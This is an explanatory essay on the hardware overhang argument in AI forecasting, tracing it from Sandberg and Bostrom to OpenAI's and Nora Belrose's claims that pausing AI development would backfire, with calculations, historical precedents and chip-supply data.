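# The hardware overhang argument and the claim that pausing AI would backfire

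## What a hardware overhang is and where the idea came from

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power, well beyond what AI currently uses, that new AI systems could use immediately. "Compute overhang" and "computing overhang" usually mean the same thing. Researchers first used the idea around 2010 to explain why a late breakthrough in AI software might be sudden. Since 2023, OpenAI and others have used it to make a different claim, that pausing AI would make AI more dangerous.

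In AI, "compute" means computing power, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations. Developers need it to train a model, which involves running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. They also need it to run the finished model on actual tasks, which is called inference. Running one copy takes far less compute than training did.

"Takeoff" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days or months and slow if it lasts years.

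### The argument of 2010

Suppose human-level AI needs both good enough hardware and good enough software, and the software turns out to be much harder. In some year, a research budget buys just enough compute to run one human-level AI, but nobody knows how to write the program. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, which is one version of Moore's law, then *t* years later the same budget buys enough for 2^(*t*/1.5) copies. That is about a thousand copies after 15 years and about a million after 30. If somebody writes the program after 15 years, the world goes from no human-level AIs to a thousand of them, or to a smaller number that think much faster than people do.

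*Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines the term in much the same way and also describes the opposite case. If the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful AI costs a great deal and stays rare for a while.

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, worked out what follows from these two cases in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They began with a forecast by several AI pioneers that hardware would match the human brain within several decades and the software would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would exist before 2060.

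The second step is the doubtful one. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the talk, Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not risen comparably. He suspected that AI research has serial bottlenecks because it depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers cannot plan until they have the previous results. Ten thousand people probably cannot do in one year what a thousand people can do in ten.

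This gives two pictures of how AI might arrive:

- If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will come early and will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little compute left over for more copies, so growth after that point can go only about as fast as the hardware supply grows.
- If software is the bottleneck, AI will come late, hardware will have long since passed the level needed, and the makers can run many copies, or very fast ones, immediately.

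So someone who is pessimistic about software should expect AI to arrive late and suddenly. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that AI would arrive late but smoothly.

The late and sudden case worried Sandberg more, since most societies would be unprepared and whoever got there first would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety. The direct remedies were to remove the software bottleneck now or slow Moore's law, but he had little faith in either. He argued that if speeding up the software were easy, somebody would already have done it, and asked, "who would want to slow down Moore's law?" A third option was to push ahead with brain emulation, a working computer copy of a scanned human brain, in the hope that hardware would be its bottleneck. Sandberg conceded that emulation could get stuck on neuroscience while hardware kept improving, which would create another overhang.

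### Bostrom's version

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took up the idea in 2012 under the name "computing overhang". Muehlhauser and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom then presented it to general readers in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) as one of two reasons control might pass from humans to machines quite suddenly. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and each redesign makes it better at the next.

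The fullest treatment is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 4 models takeoff with a simple ratio:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the skilled effort going into improving it ("optimization power"), and *R* is how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Nobody can measure any of these, and Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative. It is useful for separating two routes to a fast takeoff, a rise in *O* and a fall in *R*.

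A hardware overhang lowers *R* because, once the software works, its owners can get more out of it just by adding computers. Bostrom guessed that buying more machines might easily increase compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that custom chips might add one or two more. New factories and better chip technology would normally take years. He summed up the overhang as the likelihood that, when human-level software exists, "enough computing power may already be available to run vast numbers of copies".

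The surplus also affects how fast an AI can improve itself. If all of the effort comes from the AI, so that *O* = *I*, and *R* stays at a constant *k*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*. The solution is exponential growth, *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*), at a rate that depends on *k*. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be as short as seconds if the AI could grow at electronic speed, for example by drawing on hardware that already exists. An AI that had to wait for factories to make new chips would grow more slowly.

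His "fast" means minutes to days, and his "slow" means decades or centuries. He would call a two-year takeoff "moderate", though it is slow in the sense used here. He also cautioned that the first human-level AI might come out of a large project on expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply scale up, and that Moore's law might have run out by then. Today's leading developers train on enormous clusters of chips, which is much closer to that scenario than to a clever program on a desktop machine.

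In chapter 14 Bostrom asks whether faster progress in hardware is good news, and the overhang is one of his reasons for saying no. When chips improve quickly, programmers spend fewer hours exploring what each generation can do. They are then less likely to find the winning approach on the weakest hardware that could support it, and more likely to find it later, with compute to spare. He expected this to raise the risk in three ways:

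- People would have less time to react during the takeoff.
- It would be harder to contain a dangerous AI by limiting its hardware, since it would need fewer processors.
- Small projects could compete with large ones, which is bad if large projects are more careful.

On the other hand, he thought a faster takeoff would make it more likely that a single power ends up in charge, which might prevent later conflicts. He tentatively concluded that faster hardware progress is undesirable, though he doubted that anyone could do much about its pace.

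So in 2014 the overhang argument was mainly a complaint about chips improving too fast. But the overhang is a gap between hardware and software, so developing software sooner can also close it. Bostrom came near this idea in the same chapter, where he described a style of argument he found in Eric Drexler's writing on nanotechnology. It starts from the premise that a technology is very dangerous and concludes that we should begin developing it immediately. One step in the argument is that supporting technology is less advanced early on, so development takes longer and leaves more time to prepare. Bostrom classed this as "second-guessing" because it counts on society taking a danger seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and he suggested that there may be moral grounds for avoiding such moves.

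### The objection that the surplus gets used up

The researcher Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014, was not persuaded by chapter 4. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* (2014), she objected that the surpluses of hardware and ready-made data are one-off, and that developers will probably have used them up before AI reaches human level. The case for a fast takeoff would then depend on a huge increase in *O*, which she thought Bostrom had not shown.

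A commenter in the same thread explained that if hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly substitute for good software, it would be strange for a project to reach human level without already using a lot of it. The surplus looks large only if one imagines AI appearing fully formed. *Superintelligence 27*, a later session of the group, represented this trade-off as a set of curves, along each of which more hardware makes up for worse software and performance at Go stays the same. If such curves hold for intelligence in general, the first human-level AI will probably be an inefficient program on a giant computer, which is Sandberg's early and gradual case.

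Another participant tried to defend Bostrom's argument by suggesting that an AI's ability to use resources might jump. For example, an AI below some level may be unable to read at all, so the world's libraries are worthless to it until it can. But the same participant saw a problem with this defense. The argument then depends on the jump in ability, which needs an explanation other than the overhang.

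Grace has turned out to be right about data. Developers trained language models on a large part of the internet long before those models could do most human work, whereas Bostrom imagined an AI that would first learn to read with the understanding of a ten-year-old and then read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Hardware is a less clear case, because compute that is fully used for training one month may be free for something else the next.

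### Different things that go by the name

Writers use "overhang" for several kinds of surplus, and an argument that works for one kind may fail for another.

- Compute for running copies is the original sense. The clearest modern example is a cluster of chips on the day a training run ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe it in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: if building an AI takes more compute than running it, the end of training frees enough hardware for a large number of fast copies. This surplus can exist even if the developer was using every chip it had.
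- Compute for training bigger models is a different stock. If the largest model so far took 10,000 chips to train and some company owns 100,000, that company could try a run ten times as large without buying anything. It would still have to carry out the training, which takes time and may disappoint.
- Unspent money is not compute yet, but can quickly become compute. Bostrom's example was a program that runs on one PC, which a million dollars could scale up by a factor of thousands. This works for a single small buyer. When many buyers want chips at once, they bid up the price and have to wait for factories.
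- An algorithmic overhang is a stock of better methods that nobody has yet applied. Bostrom thought ready-made improvements of this kind possible but less likely than a surplus of data. An example would be a set of published techniques that each make training cheaper, and that no developer has yet combined in one system.
- A data overhang, which Bostrom called "content overhang", is a body of material that AI could learn from but has not, like the library in his example.
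- A capability overhang consists of abilities that a finished model already has and its users have not found. A model may solve many more arithmetic problems, for instance, once somebody thinks of asking it to reason step by step.

Some sources don't clearly separate compute from algorithms. The entry on computing overhang at LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, defines it as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example shows that old software can waste most of a machine's computing power.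 But the gains built up over fifteen years, so it is little evidence about whether such improvements arrive all at once.

### A measurement from chess

Chess allows a more careful measurement because players have numerical (Elo) ratings and programs have competed for decades. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, but its algorithms were simple by today's standards. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020), a LessWrong post, examines how little hardware a modern program would have needed to beat Kasparov.

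The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess engines. hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slowed-down versions of it and a series of older engines. To imitate a slower machine, he cut the number of positions the program could examine in a game. He then used old benchmarks to convert each setting into a processor speed, and that speed into an approximate year.

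Stockfish rated about 3,400 at full speed and fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, when slowed to 68 million instructions per second. A 100-megahertz Intel 486, which went on sale for desktop computers in 1994, executes about 70 million. With the software of the 2010s, an ordinary desktop could have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue did. hippke estimated that the overhang peaked at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

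He never ran the program on an actual 486, and he left the memory at modern levels, which may overstate how well the old machine would have performed. He estimated the error in his compute figures at perhaps 20%, and certainly below 50%, which hardly matters when the effect is a factor of hundreds.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other kinds of AI. hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, the kind of software behind today's AI. It did worse on slow hardware and needed about twice Stockfish's compute to reach a rating of 3,000. Some old machines could not run such a network at all. He pointed out that if advanced AI needs a special kind of chip, most of the world's older computers are no use for running it, and the overhang is smaller until factories have made more of those chips.

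The surplus that hippke later measured was not available in practice in 1994. The 486 was fast enough, but the program did not exist, and chess programmers took many years to write it. Meanwhile, the best engines of each period kept getting stronger. An overhang can produce a sudden jump only if the missing software arrives all at once, and chess software improved gradually.

### The takeoff debate of 2018 to 2021

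Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued at length with Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute (by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), about whether AI software is likely to arrive all at once. Christiano argued for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He wrote that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one, and it will already be changing the world. A slow takeoff in his sense therefore means AI has large effects sooner, since they begin before superintelligence exists.

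Yudkowsky commented on the essay in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published his comments that November, along with the conversation that followed. He thought Christiano's phrasing was disingenuous, because people who believe in a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, measured from 2021, even if they come early relative to superintelligence. Christiano asked in return why an AI, even if it developed without human help, would make almost no progress for a while and then suddenly make very rapid progress.

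Surplus compute was a side issue in these conversations and in the ones that followed, which Shulman and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined, but two remarks bear on it. Christiano explained the sudden success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, by saying that hardly anyone had been investing in computer Go before. On that account, jumps happen where people have neglected a problem and easy gains remain. A field that already attracts enormous investment should have fewer such gains, which is close to Grace's objection. The other remark came from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who asked the group to suppose that some reachable algorithm, unlike current methods, could do scientific reasoning at a human level without much compute. Whether such an algorithm exists, he said, is a fact about the physical world. If it does, most of the hardware now running AI would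 become surplus on the day somebody found the algorithm, even if all of it had been in use the day before.

Yudkowsky's case for sudden progress relies on possibilities of this kind. He and Soares gave a version of it in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level minds was gradual from one generation to the next, but by evolutionary standards it was too quick for other animals to adapt. They also point out that a modern data centre draws as much electricity as a small city, while a human runs on about as much as a large light bulb, so AI has a lot of room to become more efficient. An AI that needed a significant fraction of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand AIs smarter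 and much faster than people. If they are right, keeping the world's chips busy with AI does not prevent an overhang, because the next improvement in software can create a new one.

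## The argument that slowing or pausing AI makes it more dangerous

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that AGI might come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff afterwards might be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was short timelines to AGI with a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed to them "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

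Altman wanted to address the gap that had worried Bostrom by developing the software sooner. The journalist Garrison Lovely set out Altman's likely reasoning in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (Obsolete, 2024). On this reasoning, the supply of chips limits how fast takeoff can go, as in Sandberg's early and gradual case, but each year of delay weakens that limit by making compute cheaper and more plentiful.

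Altman also argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that this is not an argument for speed. Somebody who wanted a gradual transition would release one AI, wait until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. The overhang makes that wait seem harmful.

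Alexander guessed at a longer version of OpenAI's reasoning without having asked the company. Suppose people can cope with an AI of IQ 200 but not with one of IQ 1,000, so the time between the two is what matters. If research continues now, developers will use up the easy improvements in software. Getting from 200 to 1,000 will then take much bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If research stops, the easy improvements will still be there, and an AI of IQ 200 might find them and reach 1,000 on the machines it already has. The overhang in this version is largely algorithmic, a surplus of unused ideas. Alexander was skeptical. He thought the plan worked only if hurrying now really left more time later, a little time later was worth a lot of time now, and everybody behaved responsibly at the end.

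### Two objections to OpenAI's version

If AGI came very soon, developers would still be spending far less on compute than they could. A company that had built it for $100 million could try to raise $1 billion, and a government could provide much more. On this view, short timelines mean a larger surplus, in the form of unspent money.

The best reply, on which Alexander's reconstruction depends, is that turning money into chips takes time. After a ten-year halt in AI research, by contrast, a small cluster or even a laptop might be enough to run a dangerous AI. The worry is about stopping research while chips improve, and ten years of continuous research need not leave the same hardware surplus, even if AGI arrives just as late. The reply is weaker for existing chips that are used for other work, since their owners could switch them to AI much faster than a factory could make new ones.

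The other objection is that OpenAI went on to seek a large expansion in computing hardware. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. Lovely predicted that he would not get it, but calculated that even one percent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. In 2025 OpenAI secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, call the overhang argument Altman's "excuse" for rushing ahead and think his chip-building showed that it was hollow. They advise readers not to give an argument extra weight just because an AI executive has made it.

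The charge of inconsistency mostly holds, though a defender of OpenAI could answer that new chips create no overhang if developers use them all immediately. Compute and AI would then grow together, and people would see how each larger system behaves before anyone builds the next. But Altman's original argument assumed that a shortage of chips would slow the takeoff, and more chip factories would ease that shortage at just the wrong time. The inconsistency is a reason to doubt how much the argument influenced OpenAI, but a pause could still create an overhang whatever Altman's motives were.

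### The call for a six-month pause

OpenAI's statement was more supportive of slowing down than this dispute suggests. Altman wrote that it would probably be important for developers to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, quoted the second remark and answered "That point is now" in an open letter a month later.

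The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the developers could not arrange the pause quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the limit could be an amount of training compute, and that other AI research and the use of existing systems would continue. The institute did not ask chipmakers to stop improving their chips.

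That September the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI. Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organized it, and EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists the essays. Alexander summarized them in October in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organizers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Alexander thought people had signed the letter as a watered-down compromise between the positions they actually held.

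He gave two main reasons why a six-month pause appealed to so few people. First, most people expected the labs to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might change nothing. Second, if it did have an effect, hardware would keep improving during the pause and companies would rush to use it afterward, so AI would advance "in one giant jump" instead of gradually. He also worried that careful developers would lose ground to careless ones. The benefit would be six more months for researchers to learn how to control AI.

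The first two reasons can't both hold. If the labs would not have started a big training run in those six months, the pause prevents nothing, so it creates no backlog of progress to be released later.

### Belrose's premises

The fullest statement of the case against pausing came from Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) at the research group EleutherAI. The overhang argument in Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) has five premises:

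1. A realistic pause will stop developers from training larger models but will let research on better chips continue. The same chips go into consumer electronics and scientific computers, which makes hardware research politically much harder to stop.
2. The price-performance of these chips, meaning the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, will keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021.
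3. The pause will end quickly, or at least haphazardly.
4. Developers will immediately use the better hardware to train more powerful models, so capabilities will jump, perhaps far enough to start a fast takeoff.
5. A jump is more dangerous than steady progress, because people have less time to find out what is wrong with an AI and fix it.

If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a fixed budget buys 2^(*t*/2.5) times as much compute after *t* years. Belrose gives the results for ten and twenty years. The same formula covers shorter pauses:

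| Length of pause | Compute that the same money buys afterwards |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times as much |
| 3 years | 2.3 times as much |
| 10 years | 16 times as much |
| 20 years | 256 times as much |

The pause in the open letter would therefore increase what a training budget can buy by about 15%, which is hard to reconcile with a giant jump. Even a three-year pause would only slightly more than double it, and the increase becomes dramatic only with pauses of a decade or more.

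However, price-performance may be the smaller part of the surplus. Lovely reported that the compute used to train AI models grew about a hundred-millionfold between 2010 and early 2024, which means it doubled roughly every six months. Price-performance that doubles every 2.5 years accounts for a factor of only about 50 over that period. Most of the rest came from developers spending more on training and from chips better suited to AI. If companies kept buying chips at that pace during a pause, the compute available for training could double in six months and grow more than fiftyfold in three years. These are upper estimates, because a company that is not allowed to train bigger models has less reason to buy the chips.

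Belrose writes that AI capabilities follow a power law in training compute, with fairly sharply diminishing returns, and argues from this that takeoff will be slow if nobody interferes. The same law should also make the jump after a pause smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's error rate by 10%. Sixteen times the compute would then cut it by about 12%. That may matter a great deal, since small reductions in error can make new uses possible, but it would not make the AI 16 times as capable. Belrose can answer that the real problem is speed, because the gain from ten years of better hardware, whatever its size, would arrive in the time it takes to train a model or two.

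### Why a jump would be worse

Belrose fears a fast takeoff because, she argues, nobody gets a complex system right on the first try. Developers have to watch how an AI behaves, choose a correction and apply it. In a slow takeoff, each new AI is only somewhat more powerful than the last, so developers can also use well-tested previous-generation AIs to help check it. In a fast takeoff, the new AI may be much smarter than its makers and all the AIs they trust. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals comes from fast takeoffs. Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped, agrees that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try.

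*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from the same period, illustrates the reasoning with an imaginary scale of capability. One world gains a point per time step for ten steps. Another holds AI at 0 for nine steps, then gains all 10 points in the tenth. Both reach 10 at the same time, but researchers in the first world have had much longer to work with AIs at levels 5 to 9. This favors steady progress if three things are true: danger begins near level 10 rather than at 7 or 2, the pausing world regains all 10 points at once, and work on the weaker AIs teaches something that still applies to the dangerous ones.

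The essay also distinguishes the claim that an overhang might make a pause less useful than it looks from the claim that it might make the pause harmful on balance. People often confuse the two. The second is much harder to show, because the harm from the overhang would have to outweigh the benefit of delaying dangerous AI. Belrose defends the second claim, expecting the overhang to add more risk than the extra alignment research (research on getting AI to do what people want) would remove.

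### Lifting the pause gradually

The natural response is to end the pause in stages. Belrose grants that the size of the overhang depends on how fast governments lift the pause, and that an ideal policy would lift it over a fairly long period. But she argues that during that period, the compute developers may legally use will still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

This is true on her own figures, but the effect depends heavily on how quickly regulators raise the limit. If they raise it over the three years after a three-year pause until it no longer restricts anyone, permitted compute for a fixed budget has to grow by a factor of about 5.3 in those three years, compared with 2.3 if there had been no pause. Compute would then double twice as fast as normal. If regulators spread the increase over fifteen years, it would double only 20% faster than normal. If the limit rises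 at the normal rate from where it stopped and never catches up, there is no extra speed, but the unused hardware remains available to anyone willing to break the rules.

So the argument depends less on arithmetic than on Belrose's other reply, that governments won't manage a careful schedule. She expects the end of the pause to become a partisan fight that has little to do with the state of safety research, while rivals abroad catch up and the pressure to resume grows. She may be right, but a forecast about governments gives no reason to think that an overhang is inevitable. In the comments under the essay, Belrose said that slowing AI in general was more reasonable than a moratorium and harder to argue against, since the overhang problem would be less acute. She also liked the idea of regulation triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities.

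### Weaker research and flight abroad

Belrose makes two further arguments that don't depend on an overhang. The first is that a pause would damage alignment research by confining it to models no stronger than GPT-4. She calls the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 the field's last "pause". Researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study and mostly produced theory, which she thinks was of little use and sometimes misleading.

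Several people answered that there was plenty left to do with the models of 2023. One commenter guessed that GPT-4 alone could supply hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experiments. Alignment researchers had told Alexander something similar earlier that year. They said they already had enough to work on, and that more advanced models would help but were not the overwhelming factor. One told him that the case for going faster had made sense five years before, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Belrose conceded in the comments that the field would not go back to pure theory, but she still expected the work to get considerably worse. Her comparison with the years before 2020 is also weaker now, because a pause that began today would leave researchers with much stronger models than GPT-4.

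She also argues that AI development would move to places with weaker rules. Illegal labs in the pausing countries would rent computers abroad. The researchers who care least about safety would take jobs with foreign labs, perhaps remotely. Foreign governments would invest heavily to get ahead while they could.

The Future of Life Institute answered that six months is too short for others to catch up, but that doesn't address a pause of several years. A commenter on Belrose's essay addressed longer pauses. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Suppose that, without a pause, powerful AI would first arrive in 2030 from a training run of 10^30 operations. A limit of 10^23 operations per training run would outlaw models much smaller than GPT-4, and many developers could evade it or leave. A limit of 10^28 would allow runs 500 times the size of GPT-4's and still delay powerful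 AI, but few developers would have a reason to leave and few could secretly exceed it. The commenter admitted that nobody knows when powerful AI would otherwise arrive, so a regulator cannot be sure where to set the limit. Another commenter pointed out that a developer could get around a limit of 10^28 by training a hundred separate models at that limit and connecting them into one system, which would have used 10^30 operations in total.

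### If other countries carry on

Belrose's fears about foreign competition are in tension with her fears about an overhang. She assumes that the pause is not international and that AI keeps improving elsewhere at a steady but somewhat slower pace. In that case, some of the improved hardware is already in use.

If the United States and its allies pause AI development for three years, but the rest of the world keeps AI advancing as fast as it would have without the pause, the best AI at the end will be as good as it would have been anyway. American companies may then catch up very quickly with systems that already exist, but the world as a whole sees no jump. In this case, the shift of development abroad has its full effect and the overhang hardly matters. If every country pauses, the full three-year hardware surplus builds up, but development can't move abroad. If the rest of the world advances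 at half speed, the best AI ends up 18 months behind, and the corresponding gain from better hardware is a factor of about 1.5, instead of 2.3 for the full three years.

Belrose said in the comments that she meant each of her arguments to be sufficient on its own. She also opposes a global pause because she thinks the powers needed to enforce one could lead to permanent tyranny. Foreign progress could also make an overhang worse in two ways. Rivals who are catching up give governments a reason to end the pause abruptly. And if the pausing countries own most of the world's AI chips, they could push the best AI well beyond what the rest of the world had achieved once they resume. A partial pause could therefore involve both some flight abroad and some overhang, but the more AI advances abroad during the pause, the less progress remains to happen suddenly when it ends.

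## Whether AI would jump ahead after a pause

Belrose's argument depends on capabilities jumping when the pause ends. Zach Stein-Perlman, then a researcher at AI Impacts, described two simple possibilities in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). One is that AI progress follows an underlying curve, so after a three-year pause developers soon reach the point they would have reached without it. The other is that progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause leaves AI three years behind. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two, but did not know where.

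According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a collection of statistics from the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. To return to this trend after a three-year pause, the first big model would need 5^3 = 125 times the compute of the last one before the pause.

### Precedents in other technologies

If technologies usually catch up after an interruption, history should contain examples. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for some and concluded that there were none.

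He looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped a technology's progress while an important input kept improving. He went through several hundred graphs from 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 technologies, mostly on costs and quantities produced. He first looked for a clear trend, a pause, and then fast growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he tried to work out what had caused the pause. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

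The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939 as industry turned to war work. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had by then developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they still did not quite reach the trend line Heninger had extrapolated from 1920–1940. Another pause followed. Few people were competing, and the most expensive cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most. Heninger suspected that if the record had mattered more, someone would have built a jet car sooner and progress would have been smoother.

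The graph that looked most like an overhang was for optical cables, whose performance stalled, then grew rapidly and rejoined its trend. Heninger discounted it because the cause was internal to the technology. That generation of cables needed three design changes at once, while most others had needed only one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth, as physicists exhausted one design and moved on to another.

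The American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 was a better test in principle, because industry improved a great deal in those years and other countries went on making alcohol. But Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though the Great Depression may also have reduced drinking.

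A commenter proposed the interwar navies as an example of an overhang. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 nearly stopped the building of battleships until it lapsed in 1936, and naval aircraft improved greatly in the meantime. By the commenter's count, which gave small carriers less weight, the US carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger looked up the total tonnage of several navies and found something like an overhang for the United States, perhaps for Italy, and for none of the other great powers. A naval blogger who writes as Bean persuaded him that the data were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten. Bean also thought the carrier fleet grew because of the war. The size of a navy mostly depends on how much a country chooses to spend, so the case is weak evidence about whether a technology catches up by itself.

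Heninger concluded that catch-up growth is at least uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. His search supports the first claim better than the second. He did not say how many of the graphs contained an outside interruption, and if only a handful did, one partial catch-up among them is weak evidence either way.

A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, but AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper. The land speed record is the closest parallel, because jet engines kept improving while nobody was breaking records. But racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers had no reason to slow down. AI companies do buy a large share of the chips they depend on, and Heninger expected chips to improve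 more slowly if AI paused.

### What a pause does to the inputs

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023 and published in 2024, extends this point to everything developers need. It predicts that a pause would lead to less research on chips, fewer new factories, less investment in AI research and in the engineering behind large training runs, and fewer people entering the field. A shortfall in any of these could delay progress afterward. Some of the work also has to happen in sequence, so it may take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one.

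Heninger similarly argued that venture capital might return quickly once a ban ended, but that people who had moved to other careers would be harder to get back. One commenter on the 2024 essay doubted that recruitment would suffer unless the pause lasted five years or more and people everywhere expected it to go on even longer.

Another commenter argued that a three-year pause would end in a very large jump. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times as good as the earlier RTX 3090 at running AI models, so three more generations would multiply the compute that a billion dollars buys by 4^3 = 64. Algorithms had improved faster than hardware, so the commenter multiplied by another 64, which gives 4,096. Spending on the largest training runs had been tripling every year, and even if it only doubled each year, it would multiply the result by 8, to about 32,000.

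The hardware figure is too high. The 3090 and the 4090 came out two years apart, so one or two new generations come out in three years. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 3.3 over three years, somewhat more than the 2.3 implied by Belrose's doubling time. The other two factors come from inputs that price-performance leaves out.

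| Growth over three years | Price-performance at Belrose's rate | The commenter's estimate | Recent rates, from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 2.3 times | 64 times | 3.3 times |
| Spending on the largest training runs | left out | 8 times | 43 times |
| Algorithms | left out | 64 times | 1,000 times (very uncertain) |
| Combined | 2.3 times | about 32,000 times | about 140,000 times |

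So recent rates give a larger total than the commenter's, even with a smaller figure for hardware. The 32,000 is less than developers might gain in three ordinary years, and most of it would have happened without a pause. A pause can hold back this growth and release it later only to the extent that the growth continues during the pause. The essay's author raised this objection in reply, asking whether companies would keep raising their budgets along a smooth curve through a pause, and what would happen if the pause lasted ten years.

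### Who buys the chips

Belrose expected hardware research to continue partly because the same chips go into consumer electronics and scientific computers. That overlap is much smaller now. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by value, and over 90% of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. They took only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon, but that share is likely to rise. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that by 2027 AI could take 86% of 3-nanometre capacity at TSMC, the dominant maker of advanced chips, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. If AI companies cut their orders, chipmakers could no longer rely on demand from games and phones to make up the difference.

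A limit on training probably wouldn't cut those chip orders by much at first, because developers also need chips to run their finished models and to do experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes how much compute goes into testing ideas, generating data and training models that are never released. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If final training runs took a third of those developers' compute, to use an illustrative figure, they would take at most a sixth of the world total.

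Other users would want the freed capacity. A May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. This supports the commenters who said demand for running existing models would keep chipmakers busy through a pause.

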